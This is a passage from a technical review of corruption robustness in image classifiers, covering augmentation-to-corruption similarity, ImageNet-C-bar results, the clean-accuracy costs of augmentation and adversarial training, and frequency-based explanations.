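An augmentation scheme such as AugMix is a whole cloud of points, because every random draw gives a different transformation. Mintun and colleagues define the *minimal sample distance* from a scheme to a corruption as

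$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from the scheme, and the second term is the centre of the corruption's own cloud, estimated from 100 random versions of it.

Measuring the distance between the centres of the two clouds instead would penalise broad schemes. Suppose all transformations lie on a line and the corruption is at 10. One scheme always produces 6. Another produces 10 in one case out of 100 and 0 in the rest. The second scheme's nearest sample matches the corruption exactly, but its centre is at 0.1, much further from the corruption than the first scheme's.

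Which measure is better depends on whether a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The distance between centres grew steadily as the share fell, while the minimal sample distance stayed low as long as the error did.

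### 512 augmentation schemes

For the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues formed all $2^9 = 512$ subsets of the nine AugMix operations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each subset as the augmentation scheme, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and compared the errors with the minimal sample distances. The rank correlation between distance and error is 1 if both put the schemes in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

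| Corruption | Rank correlation | Corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | Fog | 0.68 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | Frost | 0.66 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | Contrast | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | Snow | 0.65 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | Pixelation | 0.35 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | JPEG compression | 0.33 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | Brightness | 0.27 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | | |

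The earlier result that shifting pictures in training protects against motion blur fits this pattern. Schemes that included horizontal shifts were much closer to motion blur than schemes without them, and had lower errors on it. Schemes that included solarize were likewise closer to impulse noise and had lower errors on it, since both solarize and impulse noise insert bright pixels. Neither augmentation brought schemes closer to the other corruption.

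AugMix, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian (which adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image) follow the same general trend. Patch Gaussian even comes close to glass blur, which makes sense because the benchmark creates glass blur by swapping nearby pixels at random.

Distance and error could be correlated across schemes even if resemblance to the corruption did not improve robustness. A scheme with more operations produces more widely spread samples, so its nearest sample will usually be closer to any given corruption. If variety also improves robustness for reasons unrelated to resemblance, distance and error would fall together.

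Another experiment avoids most of this problem by drawing every training alteration from the same scheme. Mintun and colleagues generated 100,000 AugMix alterations (without the consistency penalty) and sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They then trained networks on fixed subsets of the closest, the furthest or randomly chosen alterations. Ordinary AugMix training uses about five million different alterations, but around 1,000 random ones were enough to match it, and about 100 of the closest were enough to do better. Training on the furthest ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

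Training on just the closest alterations beat full AugMix by only about 1 point, even though the network saw helpful alterations all the time instead of occasionally. This small difference is a large part of why the researchers are hopeful about broad training, since a developer can add augmentations aimed at many other corruptions and lose little on those already covered.

Part of the benefit comes from the averages that many image networks record during training and use to rescale the activations in each layer. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on clean pictures and changed only these averages, recording them again on augmented pictures. Minimal sample distance still predicted the resulting errors, though less well than after full training.

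### Selecting ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. They produced each corruption at ten strengths, and a person could still make sense of the images at every strength.

Heavy damage moves a picture further in the feature space, so choosing the most distant corruptions would have favoured the most destructive ones. To avoid this, they assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruption types at five severities, and allowed only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within one point of its error on ImageNet-C. For each set, they measured how far every new corruption was from the nearest ImageNet-C corruption. They ranked the 30 types by how much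 each contributed to this distance on average, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make a particular method fail.

The ten corruption types are blue sample noise (dark specks), plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise (soft, cloudy patterns), single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and caustic refraction, which imitates looking through rippling water. A companion set for CIFAR-10 also has ten types, some of them different.

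### How much of each gain survives

The table compares ResNet-50 errors on the two test sets. The last column is the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the improvement on ImageNet-C, both relative to ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
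| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Stylized-ImageNet adds pictures repainted in the style of artworks. The learned noise is the version with 3-by-3 blocks from Rusak and colleagues. Mintun and colleagues used published networks with somewhat different training settings for the learned noise and the two DeepAugment rows, so those comparisons are less exact.

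AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps nearly five times as large a share of its gain on the new corruptions. The similarity argument predicts this difference, because Patch Gaussian covers one small region of the space of transformations and AugMix covers many. On the CIFAR-10 version, the methods keep more of their gains but rank in the same order: 80% for AutoAugment, 70% for AugMix and 33% for Patch Gaussian.

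Mintun and colleagues designed ImageNet-C-bar to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for networks with ordinary training. They also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to things other than augmentation, such as a better architecture or far more training data. Three of them made fewer errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

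Averages over ten types hide a lot, as AutoAugment's gain did, which nearly vanished without two of the types. Here are the errors by type for three of the other methods:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Patch Gaussian | AugMix | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sample noise | 68.6% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 76.7% | 67.4% | 48.0% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 69.7% |
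| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 39.8% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 30.6% |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.1% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.5% | 76.4% | 74.3% |

The first three rows account for about 85% of the total gain for both AugMix and its combination with DeepAugment. Over the other seven types, the average gain is only 1.1 points for AugMix and 2.0 for the combination. These averages are pessimistic, because removing the three best results after seeing them is bound to make a method look worse. For Patch Gaussian, blue sample noise alone accounts for about three quarters of the small gain that remains.

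Modas and colleagues ran a second test on the same ten types, with PRIME included. They report accuracy rather than error:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 40.0% | – |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 46.5% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 48.3% | 62% |
| PRIME | 55.0% | 49.6% | 61% |

AugMix's share is 71% in this test and 60% in the earlier one, so the shares are accurate to perhaps ten points. They also depend on the data, since the same three methods kept 54%, 48% and 45% of their gains on the 100-category subset of ImageNet.

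PRIME's results are more evenly spread than those of the older methods. On full ImageNet it improved accuracy on all ten types, including a 12-point gain on plasma noise, where AugMix slightly reduced accuracy. With the same three types left out as before, the average gain was 5.3 points for PRIME, 3.1 for DeepAugment and 2.0 for AugMix. Of these methods, PRIME provides the best evidence that a wider set of augmentations helps with corruptions that look unlike those in the usual benchmark. On the smaller dataset, however, it reduced accuracy on the checkerboard by 7 points.

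### Where the similarity measure fails

Besides misplacing blue sample noise, the measure used to select ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions predicts errors poorly for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is difficult because it is a single property that varies greatly between pictures, so an average over pictures may represent it badly. For fog, distance and error correlate reasonably well across the 512 schemes, but fog's distance to AutoAugment does not predict AutoAugment's error.

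Blue sample noise is the more serious case, because it is in the test set and every method improved on it substantially. It resembles impulse noise, so part of the apparent transfer to an unlike corruption is probably transfer to a similar one, which would make the surviving shares too high.

Resemblance can't easily explain the results for Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of pictures repainted as artworks. These pictures look unlike every corruption in either set, yet training on them helped three times as much on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues think that the repainting mainly teaches a network to ignore fine texture, which would help with corruptions that disturb fine detail, and ImageNet-C has more of those. The same training can thus help with corruptions that look different from each other, and a measure of appearance will miss the connection.

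### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) combines three sources of variety. About half of the training pictures are artificial, made by an image generator that imitates the original dataset. A second network repaints some of the pictures in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. TrivialAugment then applies randomly chosen operations. With added noise, randomly erased patches and a long training run, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C reached 93.54%.

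The same network scored 88.4% on the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, which contains unlike corruptions. Shorter runs allow a comparison with ordinary training. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. "C" stands for each dataset's usual corruptions, and "C-bar" stands for the unlike ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10: C | C-bar | CIFAR-100: C | C-bar | TinyImageNet: C | C-bar |
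|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 70.5% | 48.1% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Artificial pictures only | 72.8% | 74.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| TrivialAugment only | 87.1% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 58.6% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| All three sources | 91.4% | 86.1% | 71.1% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

On unlike corruptions, the full method keeps 79%, 65% and 56% of its gain on the three datasets, which matches the 2021 pattern of a real but smaller improvement. TrivialAugment uses the same operations as AutoAugment, including changes to contrast and brightness. CIFAR-10-C also tests contrast and brightness, so some of the gain on the usual corruptions comes from specified perturbations.

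The row for artificial pictures is more unusual because their gains on unlike corruptions are at least as large as their gains on the usual ones. These pictures are additional examples rather than perturbed ones. On TinyImageNet they also raised clean accuracy by 11 points, so the network probably became a better classifier overall instead of learning to resist particular distortions. This matches the results for the five networks that Mintun and colleagues tested, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation and did not shrink consistently on the new set.

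The best method can also differ between the two test sets. On CIFAR-100, Siedel and colleagues compared their three-part method with an older combination that blends pairs of pictures and adds noise inside the network. The three-part method scored almost 3 points higher on the usual corruptions but 0.8 points lower on the unlike ones.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) changes the network instead of the pictures. It modifies the first layer, a bank of small filters that respond to patterns such as edges. During the first five passes through the training data, the method adds noise and contrast changes to some pictures and measures how much the filters' outputs change. It keeps the more stable half of the filters, replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the stable ones, and freezes the whole bank for the rest of training.

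They tested on ImageNet-C-bar too, with uneven results. The table gives mean corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet-C before | After | ImageNet-C-bar before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 72.4% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 with TrivialAugment | 70.3% | 67.7% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.6% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
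| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6% | 50.7% | 53.1% | 50.1% |

For the plain ResNet-50, the gain falls from 4.3 points on the usual corruptions to 1.2 on unlike ones, and with AugMix the gain becomes a small loss. For VGG-19 and the more modern ConvNeXt, the gains on unlike corruptions are at least as large as those on the usual ones. Nothing in the method's design obviously explains the difference, and some of it may be chance. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller network eight times, its accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%.

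The method also uses some of the benchmark's corruptions, because it chooses its filters with noise and contrast, which are both in ImageNet-C. When Yang and colleagues chose the filters with solarize instead, the smaller network's gain on ImageNet-C fell from 2.0 points to 0.9. With a broad random mixture of operations, the gain was 1.8 points. They also tested the method on six models that label every pixel of a street scene, using photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Two models improved, by 1.6 and 3.8 points, and the other four changed by 0.3 points or less.

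## What is lost: clean accuracy and other kinds of robustness

Training on altered pictures can also make a classifier worse on ordinary photographs and on perturbations unlike those it was trained on. How much worse depends mainly on the method.

### Clean accuracy by method

Rusak and colleagues list the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, next to their accuracy on ImageNet-C:

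| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1% | 49.2% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% |
| Stylised pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% |
| Learned noise and stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% |

Noise training cost at most 0.2 points on clean pictures. Stylised pictures cost 1.5 points, and AugMix gained 1.4. (Rusak and colleagues took the AugMix network from its developers, so part of that gain may come from a different training recipe.)

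Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy far more. In a separate comparison by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for one trained normally.

### What keeps the cost low

Rusak and colleagues left half of each training batch clean. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, instead added Gaussian noise of random strength, between 0 and 0.4, to every training picture. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.2% to 74.3%, about ten times the loss that Rusak and colleagues saw with stronger noise. The clean half of each batch probably explains much of this difference, but Rusak and colleagues also started from a pretrained network.

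Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that training with stronger noise made networks more robust to noise but less accurate on clean pictures. A 200-layer ResNet's accuracy on clean pictures was 78.6% with ordinary training, 78.7% with mild noise and 78.1% with stronger noise.

A larger network might have room to learn both clean and noisy pictures, but the evidence is weak. In these experiments, training with noise lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and didn't lower the 200-layer version's. However, Lopes and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each network, and the larger one lost accuracy when they increased the noise. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 2.1 points for a smaller network and 2.2 for a larger one.

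Patch Gaussian, which confines the noise to a random square of the picture, works better. The table gives results for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Mean corruption error is relative to ordinary training, which scores 100. Cutout replaces the square with a flat colour.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100 |
| Cutout | 96.8% | 127 |
| Gaussian noise everywhere | 94.1% | 89 |
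| Gaussian noise in a square | 96.6% | 80 |

Outside the square, the fine detail is intact and the network can still learn from it. On ImageNet, the patches only halved ResNet-50's loss of clean accuracy from noise, from 0.8 points to 0.4, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Patch Gaussian also kept just 13% of its gain on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, which shows that a method can lose little clean accuracy and still transfer poorly.

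### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a robust model can lose accuracy on clean pictures because it has to give up features that help on those pictures but are easy to disturb.

They show this with an artificial problem. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centred on $0.03y$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier can therefore get well above 95% accuracy only by using the weak features.

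An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the centre of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack, five points below the averaging classifier's clean accuracy.

No cleverer classifier can escape this. If its clean error is $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

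$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

To see why, compare attacked examples of label 1 with clean examples of label −1. Their weak features now have the same distribution. The strong feature equals 1 in 95% of the attacked examples and in 5% of the clean ones, so no input is more than 19 times as common in the first group as in the second. If a classifier wrongly answers "1" on a share $\delta$ of the clean −1 examples, it can therefore correctly answer "1" on at most a share $19\delta$ of the attacked examples. Clean accuracy of 99% thus limits accuracy under attack to 19%. The argument doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so more data can't raise this limit.

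Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by letting it use only the strongly related pixels. Adding the weakly related ones back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

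Photographs also contain fragile features. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to only their finest detail. These pictures look almost blank to a person, yet the networks classified more than half of them correctly.

### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the artificial problem differs from classifying photographs, where developers normally choose perturbations too small for people to notice and people classify both the original and perturbed images correctly. They conclude that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, and that the difficulty is finding it from a limited number of examples. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that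 people ignore.

Raghunathan and colleagues show that extra examples can raise the clean error even when they are correctly labelled. Suppose the target equals the first input plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many weights fit it, and the minimum-norm solution is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, changes the minimum-norm solution to (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

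If the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the clean error is the sum over inputs of the squared weight error times the input's variance. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two inputs, the clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. One more example that separated the first input from the second would bring it to zero. The increase occurs because there are too few examples to determine all the weights, and it disappears once there are enough.

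A test of this on CIFAR-10 used robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier first labels 500,000 extra images and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original ones. The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
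| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6, when each adversarially trained network is compared with the ordinary network trained on the same pictures. So a shortage of data accounts for a good part of the drop. The remaining 4.6 points could come from fragile features, or could shrink further with more data. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), reports that self-training removed most of the drop in a simple curve-fitting problem.

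The two groups also report opposite trends as training data increases. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it as they added more. The loss remained when they included clean pictures in the training batches. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank as they added labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. The two findings can both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for small perturbations, the gap in clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, but for perturbations large enough to change the correct answer, it never closes.

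Training on some perturbations does not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, and raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 0.2% to 67.7%.

### Labels that no longer fit

Both explanations assume that the label still fits the altered picture. Heavy augmentation can break this assumption. For instance, a small random crop of a picture of a car may show only a wheel.

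Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six trained ImageNet classifiers on cropped pictures. On average, accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the picture remained, but this threshold was 8% for some categories and around 50% for others. The same crop can therefore preserve the label for one category but not for another.

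If wrong labels are harmful, lowering the network's target confidence on heavily altered pictures should help. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*. In one version, the target probability for the labelled category was 1 for an unaltered picture, 0.925 for an alteration at half strength and 0.7 at full strength. Lower target confidence generally helped when training used one kind of alteration, such as erasing a random patch or adding noise, and it allowed training with larger erased patches.

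Softening the labels no longer helped when training used the varied operations of TrivialAugment. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.8% with softened labels and 96.6% with ordinary ones, a difference within the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy fell slightly, and a more aggressive softening lowered accuracy on corruptions from 31.0% to 26.4%. Destroyed labels seem to matter most when one alteration dominates the training. In a broad mixture they do little harm on average, though the average could hide larger effects in particular cases.

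### Categories that lose while the average rises

Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with crops of varying severity, from the whole picture down to 8% of it. Stronger cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Cropping also reduced accuracy on some classes in another dataset. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species, the cropping in the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

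Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that 12.3% of ImageNet categories did worse with random crops than with fixed central ones, with cassette players losing 22 points. Balestriero and colleagues applied a stricter statistical test to the hypothesis that cropping had helped. The test rejected it for 4.5% of categories with ResNet-50 but only 0.1% with a small ConvNeXt. By the same test, weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters that doesn't alter images, also failed to help 30% of categories with ResNet-50.

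Part of the loss comes from the test labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the networks using corrected labels that allow several right answers per picture. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, and cropping mostly changed which of the two names the network chose. Over the 50 worst-hit categories, accuracy fell by an average of 5 points with the original labels but only 1 point with the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest under the strongest cropping.

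Cropping still makes some real mistakes more common. Kirichenko and colleagues class about 53% of the confusions it made worse as fine distinctions, such as frying pan and wok. Another 21% involve objects that often appear together, 16% involve nearly identical categories, and 10% involve unrelated things such as bath towels and pillows.

The car and the wheel explain how these mistakes arise. A network that has seen many crops of wheels labelled "car" will call a wheel a car, so the wheel category suffers from the cropping of *cars*. This also explains why an obvious remedy fails. Balestriero and colleagues had turned off cropping for the categories it harmed, and those categories did no better. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced it for the categories that wrongly attracted other pictures:

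| Cropping | All categories | 50 worst-hit | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed categories | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 categories that attract mistakes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The method in the last row recovers almost half of the loss on the worst-hit categories and lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points. All these experiments concern cropping, which nearly every image classifier uses anyway. But Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions with random editing operations, colour changes and blended pictures.

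### High and low spatial frequencies

A network can keep its clean accuracy and still become more fragile in some other way. Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise did little for robustness to fog and contrast changes. Yin and colleagues found that it seriously harmed robustness to both, and they explain this through spatial frequency.

Any picture is a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad differences, such as a bright sky above a dark field, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as feathers and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so a larger share of it is in the high ones. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change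 the low frequencies.

To measure a network's sensitivity to one frequency, Yin and colleagues add a single wave to the test pictures:

$$X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the picture and $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of total size 1, whose frequency and direction depend on $i$ and $j$. The number $v$ sets the wave's strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. They record the error rate for each wave and plot the results as a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

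Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training made networks far more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the very lowest. When the researchers added noise made up only of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

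This fits the earlier suggestion that training on noise makes a network rely on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs. The two-feature example from the theory also applies here if fine detail replaces colour and broad patterns replace shape.

### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

The results for individual corruptions fit this account. All figures are accuracies except those in the last row, where ordinary training scores 100 and lower is better.

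| Test | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

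Noise training raised average accuracy by 6 points but improved the mean corruption error by only 2. Like the AlexNet version, this measure gives the most weight to changes on corruptions the baseline handled well. The ordinary network's error on fog was 10%, so an increase to 28% counts as 280. On shot noise, a fall from 32% to 8% counts as 24. Adversarial training looks better than ordinary training on average accuracy but worse on mean corruption error.

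Adversarial training also lowered raw accuracy on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues report a fall from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a 152-layer network, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. Some of this drop reflects the lower clean accuracy.

Including clean pictures in the batch also seems to protect against this kind of loss. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet network, trained with noise on every picture, lost 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. Rusak and colleagues' network, trained on batches in which half the pictures were clean, lost 2 points on fog and none on contrast.

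Noise training could affect a network in ways other than shifting it towards low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues also produced the shift directly. They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network and trained it on ordinary pictures. The network gained 31 points on glass blur and 7 on shot noise, but lost 8 on fog and 13 on contrast. Noise training produces much the same pattern, which is good evidence that frequency is responsible.

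### Where the frequency account fails

Robustness to fog depends on more than frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise built to have the same frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the harshest, even though it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a photograph's content, but needs the low ones. Another possible reason is that the benchmark's fog also reduces the contrast of the original picture, while added noise does not.

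Training on varied perturbations works better than matching frequencies. AutoAugment's developers tuned it for clean accuracy alone, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations before training. AutoAugment still did better than ordinary training on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C except pixelation. Two of the remaining operations stretch the range of brightness, so the 13-point gain on contrast is not entirely due to transfer to a different type of corruption.

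Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions but one, holding out 13 types in turn. Accuracy on the held-out type rose in 12 cases, including fog and contrast, and fell by less than a percentage point for brightness. Clean accuracy averaged 95.5%, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. Most of the held-out types closely resembled others in the training set, so the results are only weak evidence about dissimilar corruptions, but they show that one network can improve on noise without getting worse on fog.

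### The cost in large pretrained models

Recent measurements mostly concern CLIP, which can classify pictures into categories it never trained on by comparing them with written descriptions. Adversarial fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can badly damage this ability. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results for three versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. On clean pictures from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the original model scored 42.6% and the fine-tuned versions scored 16.4%, 18.1% and 21.1%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under very small attacks from almost zero to between 11% and 13%. These figures come from a single dataset, whose pictures are very unlike those used for fine-tuning.

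The fine-tuning data and objective affect how much clean accuracy is lost. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on adversarially perturbed web images with captions, the kind of data CLIP was originally trained on. Averaged over its test datasets, the best version reached 55.8% accuracy on clean images and 38.4% under attack. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of any other method that fine-tunes with labels or captions, but FARE, which uses neither, kept more.

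In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located the gains and losses inside the network. They replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one after another with those of a version fine-tuned by FARE. Replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack on one dataset from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the next component, the first attention module, raised it to 80.7%. The new first layer suppressed high frequencies, as noise training and adversarial training had done in the much smaller networks studied by Yin and colleagues.

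On an unfamiliar dataset of flowers, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack declined as Nie and colleagues replaced more of the deeper layers. They attribute this to overfitting to the ImageNet pictures used for fine-tuning. On ImageNet itself, clean accuracy fell as the early layers made the model more robust. Both main explanations thus seem to apply within one model. The early layers may lose fine detail that was useful but fragile, while the later ones may adapt too closely to limited data.

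Nie and colleagues therefore left all of CLIP's parameters unchanged, blurred the input slightly and added a fixed attention pattern near the start of the network. Averaged over 16 datasets, their method's clean accuracy was 10.8% higher than FARE's, and its accuracy under attack was 4.4% higher. It used about 2,000 training images, compared with 1.28 million for FARE.

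## Adversarial training tested on attacks it did not include

Adversarial training somewhat reduces a network's accuracy on clean inputs but protects it against a particular set of attacks. This protection is of little use if an attacker can switch to a different attack, so researchers have tested adversarially trained networks on attacks left out of their training.

### How adversarial training works

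Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the worst-case loss over a threat model $S$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

$S$ usually contains every change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$ and that keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Researchers measure size in three main ways:

| Limit | Formula | Meaning |
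|---|---|---|
| Per value ($L_\infty$) | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | No single value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ |
| Total size ($L_2$) | $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$ | The root of the summed squares is at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Sum ($L_1$) | $\sum_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | The changes, ignoring their signs, add up to at most $\varepsilon$ |

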